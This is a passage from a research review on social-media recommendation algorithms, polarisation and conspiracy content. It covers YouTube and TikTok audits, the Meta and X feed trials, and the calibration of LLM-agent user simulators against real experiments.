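The results concern exposure. The researchers did not measure attitudes before and after, so the results do not show that seeing posts with values people disliked changed their own values. Regular exposure to such posts might persuade people, harden their views or merely annoy them. The analysis of amplification also covers only accounts that people already followed, so it leaves out posts that the algorithm recommends from strangers.

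In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues reached a compatible result on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets the engagement algorithm picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but Milli and colleagues warn that it might also reinforce echo chambers.

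Both studies are evidence against a common assumption in user models, that people engage most with items that match their preferences. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users behave this way, and a model fitted on that assumption would count an angry reply as evidence that the item matched the user's preferences. A better model would predict likes, replies and viewing time separately, and would allow users to reply to an item because they object to it.

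### Who chooses the conspiracy videos

Most of the research on recommendations of conspiracy and extreme content concerns YouTube. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites an early audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that traced paths towards radical channels through YouTube's channel recommendations. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos of this kind. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid tested whether it did in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). For more than a year they collected the videos that YouTube suggested after clips from over a thousand news and information channels, and used a classifier to identify conspiracy videos among them. These became much rarer in the months after the announcement, then partly recovered, and by the end were about 40 per cent less common than at the time of the announcement.

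The study's program watched videos without logging in, so it measured what YouTube recommends to someone with no viewing history. A person who has watched moon-landing videos for years gets different recommendations, and the study could not show whether that person would have found the next video without them.

*Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used bots to separate the recommender's influence on viewing from that of people's own choices. One bot copied a real person's whole viewing history. Other bots copied the first part of the same history and then chose only from YouTube's recommendations, by a fixed rule. Any later difference between the first bot and the others came from the person's own choices. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people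 did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 views.

Since at least 2019, YouTube's heavy partisans seem to have chosen their own material, and the recommender has, if anything, moderated what they watch. This is the best evidence against the idea that algorithms drag people down rabbit holes. However, bots cannot rule out that the histories they copy reflect tastes that earlier recommendations created, just as X users kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them. The method also measured partisan viewing, which overlaps only partly with viewing of conspiracy theories.

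Other platforms may behave differently. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with "sock puppets", researcher-controlled accounts that pose as ordinary users. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) also used sock puppets to study topics including vaccination. Its labelling rules count a video that mocks false claims about vaccines as supporting vaccination, which avoids the common mistake of counting debunking as misinformation.

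For *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, the reporter Harrison Dupré (2026) opened a new account, searched for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", and tapped on some of the antisemitic posts in the results, without liking or following anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Meta replied that a new account created to engage with certain content was "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

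Meta's objection is fair in that one account cannot show how many people receive such a feed. But the experiment did not need a typical user to show that Instagram will quickly build this feed for an account that has shown only slight interest. A second account that made the same searches but ignored the hateful posts would have shown how much the tapping contributed.

Researchers can give two artificial accounts identical histories and change a single action, which is impossible with people. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* cautions that the results may not hold for real users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to run the audits, so that researchers can include many more accounts. Because artificial accounts have no beliefs to change, these audits test a platform's recommendation policy but barely test the user model,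 which is the doubtful part of any simulator.

Trials with people also provide little evidence about conspiracy content. Untrustworthy content rose under Facebook's chronological feed, so the algorithm's amplification of such sources was below 0.6 relative to that feed. But according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, audits of X have found that its algorithm amplifies low-credibility content. Nyhan and colleagues measured belief in false claims and found no effect. However, their intervention removed only about 0.6 views a day from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, so they would probably have found no effect even if such content does persuade people.

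### The chronological feed in simulation and in life

Larooij and Törnberg's agents spread their attention much more evenly when posts from strangers appeared in chronological order. The data from X are consistent with the simulation, as posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The difference shows that the algorithm selects popular posts, which is close to what the simulation assumed, so the agreement is reassuring but not very informative.

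The simulation matches real feeds less well on partisan voices. In the simulation, chronological order gave the more partisan users relatively more influence. On Facebook and Instagram, it increased the amount of political content. On X, however, political activists wrote 21.5 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent of those in the algorithmic one, while news outlets had more than twice the share in the chronological feed. A simulator with one generic "engagement algorithm" can't accurately represent both Meta's platforms and X.

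The clearest effect in the Meta trial was that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation could not have produced this, because the program decides when each agent acts and no agent can get bored and leave.

In the simulated debate about remote work, recommendations increased polarisation, but Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in issue polarisation between algorithmic and chronological feeds. One reason may be that language-model agents are too easily swayed. The simulation also gave the recommender to every user, whereas on Facebook the participants' friends still used the algorithm. A fair comparison would give the new feed to the same small fraction of simulated users as in the Facebook experiment.

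Results from simulated and real users match most closely on tone. In the remote-work simulation, polite posts persuaded opponents more than rude ones did. In the trials, demoting hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party, while reducing exposure to their own side had no measurable effect. The simulation measured persuasion and the trials measured dislike, so the results don't exactly confirm each other, but both suggest that a policy should give more weight to a post's tone towards opponents than to which side it comes from.

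### Fitting a user model to a trial

A researcher could calibrate a user model by rebuilding a real trial inside the simulator. The simulated users start with the participants' attitudes and feeds, the same proportion of them get the new ranking, and they answer the same survey on the same dates. The researcher adjusts the model until the simulated difference between the groups matches the real one, then tests whether it predicts the result of a different trial without further adjustment. For example, a model fitted to the week-long experiment on X could be tested on the six-month trial.

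Even null results can rule out user models. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, a strong-left user becomes as partisan as the rules allow after 12 items from the other side. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, treated participants saw roughly 16 additional posts a day from sources on the other side, or about 1,400 over three months, and their attitudes did not measurably harden. The comparison is rough because many of those posts had nothing to do with politics, but a hardening effect of 5.5 per cent per item would still have been very hard to miss.

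The same trial shows why simulated users need to be calibrated against surveys as well as clicks. Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts reacted to a larger share of the ones they did see, with active engagement up by 0.13 standard deviations. Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule predicts this pattern, in which people see more opposing posts and then click more on posts from their own side. A researcher who fitted a model only to engagement might conclude that opposing posts had hardened people's views, but the surveys showed no such hardening. More likely, like-minded posts had become scarce, or only the most appealing ones still reached the top of the feed.

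Some of the data needed for this work now exist. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million engagement actions, which they can link to surveys of the same people. That is plenty of data for modelling clicks, but there is much less for modelling attitudes. The final survey had 3,739 responses, spread over five rankings and a control group.

Small samples make estimates of the most important parameters imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the calmer feed on X runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so two simulators could differ 27-fold in how strongly hostile posts affect people and both be consistent with that experiment. Training should therefore cover the whole interval, because a policy that looks good only near the top of it relies on an effect that may be close to zero.

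These trials did not measure some of the quantities a simulator needs. None changed the ranking for an entire society, so none measured how much people influence one another when all their feeds change at once. Stray and colleagues expect this influence to increase the benefit, since less polarised users share less polarising content, and they expect creators to adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither comes with an estimate that a simulator could use. The trials also didn't follow new users from their first day, or anyone for years.

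Researchers also haven't measured how heavy exposure to conspiracy content affects belief, and they may never do so. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it partly for ethical reasons, and those reasons are stronger for a feed full of conspiracy videos. It would be ethical and informative to remove such videos from the feeds of randomly chosen people who already watch a lot of them. But if beliefs persist after the videos are gone, as users on X kept following accounts after the algorithm was turned off, this experiment will underestimate the videos' effect.
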